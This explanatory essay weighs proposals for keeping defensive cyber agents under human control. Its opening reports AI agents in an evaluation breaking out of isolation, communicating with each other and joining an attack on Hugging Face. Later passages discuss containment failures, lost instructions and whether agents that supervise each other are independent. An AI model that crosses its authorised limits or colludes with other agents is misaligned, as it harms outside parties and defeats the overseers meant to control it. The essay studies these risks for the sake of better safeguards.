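In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its August 2026 investigation that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The case shows that agents can cross a declared boundary if it isn't enforced. It doesn't show how often a defence agent would leave its authorised domain, because these were not defence agents.

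Controls on an agent can also fail because of an ordinary software bug, without the agent evading them. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a bug, confirmed by Microsoft in February 2026, that let its Copilot assistant summarise confidential emails for weeks, even though customers had set labels and policies to prevent this.

The NCSC published its interim advice on 20 August, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes that formal guidance will eventually replace it. Turner reports that the agency recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks that the layers still work. The agency also advises operators to block network connections by default and allow only those the agent needs.

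An agent can also lose the limits in its instructions during a long task. When a conversation grows too long, software may condense the earlier part and drop a rule such as "never isolate a server". The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions, though a limit enforced outside the model would not need repeating.

The NCSC warns that stopping an agent's own program may not be enough to halt it, so operators may also have to cut its network access and its link to the underlying model. A defender would then need simpler defences, such as a fixed firewall rule, to take over.

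These failures also matter for proposals to have agents supervise each other. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* suggests having a second agent check new tasks against policy and several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. Such checks could keep up with an agent when people cannot. But they help only if the agents are independent, and METR's findings are a reason to test whether they are.

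### What the proposals would change

The main proposals overlap a good deal, but they would change different things.

| Proposal | What it would change | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CSET and the Alan Turing Institute | People could inspect an agent's decisions, follow its work, redirect it and stop it, and the agent would have protection against theft and compromise | How quickly people must be able to intervene |
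| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Agents would do only low-risk tasks, and people would approve any high-impact action | How to stop a fast attack on an important system |
| The NCSC's interim advice | Organisations would match human involvement to the possible consequences and could halt agents at once | Who will be awake to halt them |
| Yazdinejad and colleagues | Designers would build in limits, thresholds for calling a person, audits and cross-border coordination | What the thresholds should be |
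| Csernatoni and Pawlak | Organisations that use agents would have to monitor and restrict them after deployment | How to oversee military agents that EU law excludes |
| Dotterrer and colleagues | Researchers would build more realistic training environments and better explanations, while governments wrote national rules | What to do until the research succeeds |

The official guidance would restrict agents most, but it is not binding. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Two months after it was published, Britain's agency, the NCSC, published its plan for Cyber Shield, whose agents would make significant changes to working systems in real time. That plan is compatible with the guidance only if the agents are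 deployed after the research that the NCSC says it still needs.

Of Yazdinejad and colleagues' four principles, cross-border coordination is the least developed in the other proposals. Operators of connected power grids could agree before an emergency which traffic their agents may block and whom they must notify. This should work reasonably well between neighbouring operators who know each other. It would help less with an attack routed through a server whose owner the defender does not know, because the defender would not know whom to contact.

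Csernatoni and Pawlak also propose that ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, coordinate shared channels for reporting strange behaviour by agents. If several companies reported the same odd behaviour, investigators could recognise a faulty update or a coordinated attack sooner. The two authors would require political approval and a written risk assessment for high-risk deployments. These steps suit the decision to deploy an agent, which can take months, but not the agent's individual responses afterwards.

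Dotterrer and colleagues recommend building domestic rules before agreeing on international ones. They suggest the EU AI Act as one starting point, an odd choice for military cyber agents, which the Act excludes. Their call for more realistic training environments, which Hicks and colleagues also make, is more convincing, because supervisors have little idea how an agent trained on perfect information will behave on a real network.

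### Approval at every step

British defence policy supports keeping a person in the loop, according to LASR's *Human in the loop (HITL)*, which explains that someone must be responsible when an AI system makes a wrong decision. The usual objection is that requiring approval at every step loses the speed that justified using the agent. Dotterrer and colleagues make this point about offensive operations, and add that errors build up unnoticed if people check too rarely. Both concerns also apply to defensive agents.

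If a response has 12 steps and a person takes five minutes to approve each one, the agent spends an hour waiting. If only the most drastic step needs approval, the wait falls to five minutes, and the agent can copy logs and slow suspicious connections in the meantime. The hour's delay is a good reason not to require approval for every step, but the official guidance asks for approval only of high-impact actions.

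Waiting for human approval is harder to justify when a drastic step is also urgent, such as disabling an administrator's account that a thief may be using. A manager could approve that response in advance for named accounts, provided that two independent detectors agree, the block expires after 15 minutes and an emergency account stays open. The agent would then act without waiting, and the manager would be responsible for the result.

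Even with advance approval, an agent can make errors that nobody notices. Reviewers could look for them by checking a random sample of the agent's actions afterwards. If 1% of its actions are mistaken, a sample of 50 has about a 39% chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). To raise that chance to 95%, reviewers would have to check about 300 actions, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each.

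Sampling works best for small mistakes that an agent keeps repeating, such as blocking the same supplier every week. It would not prevent a single action that locks out an entire organisation, so the agent would still need a cap on how many accounts it may disable.
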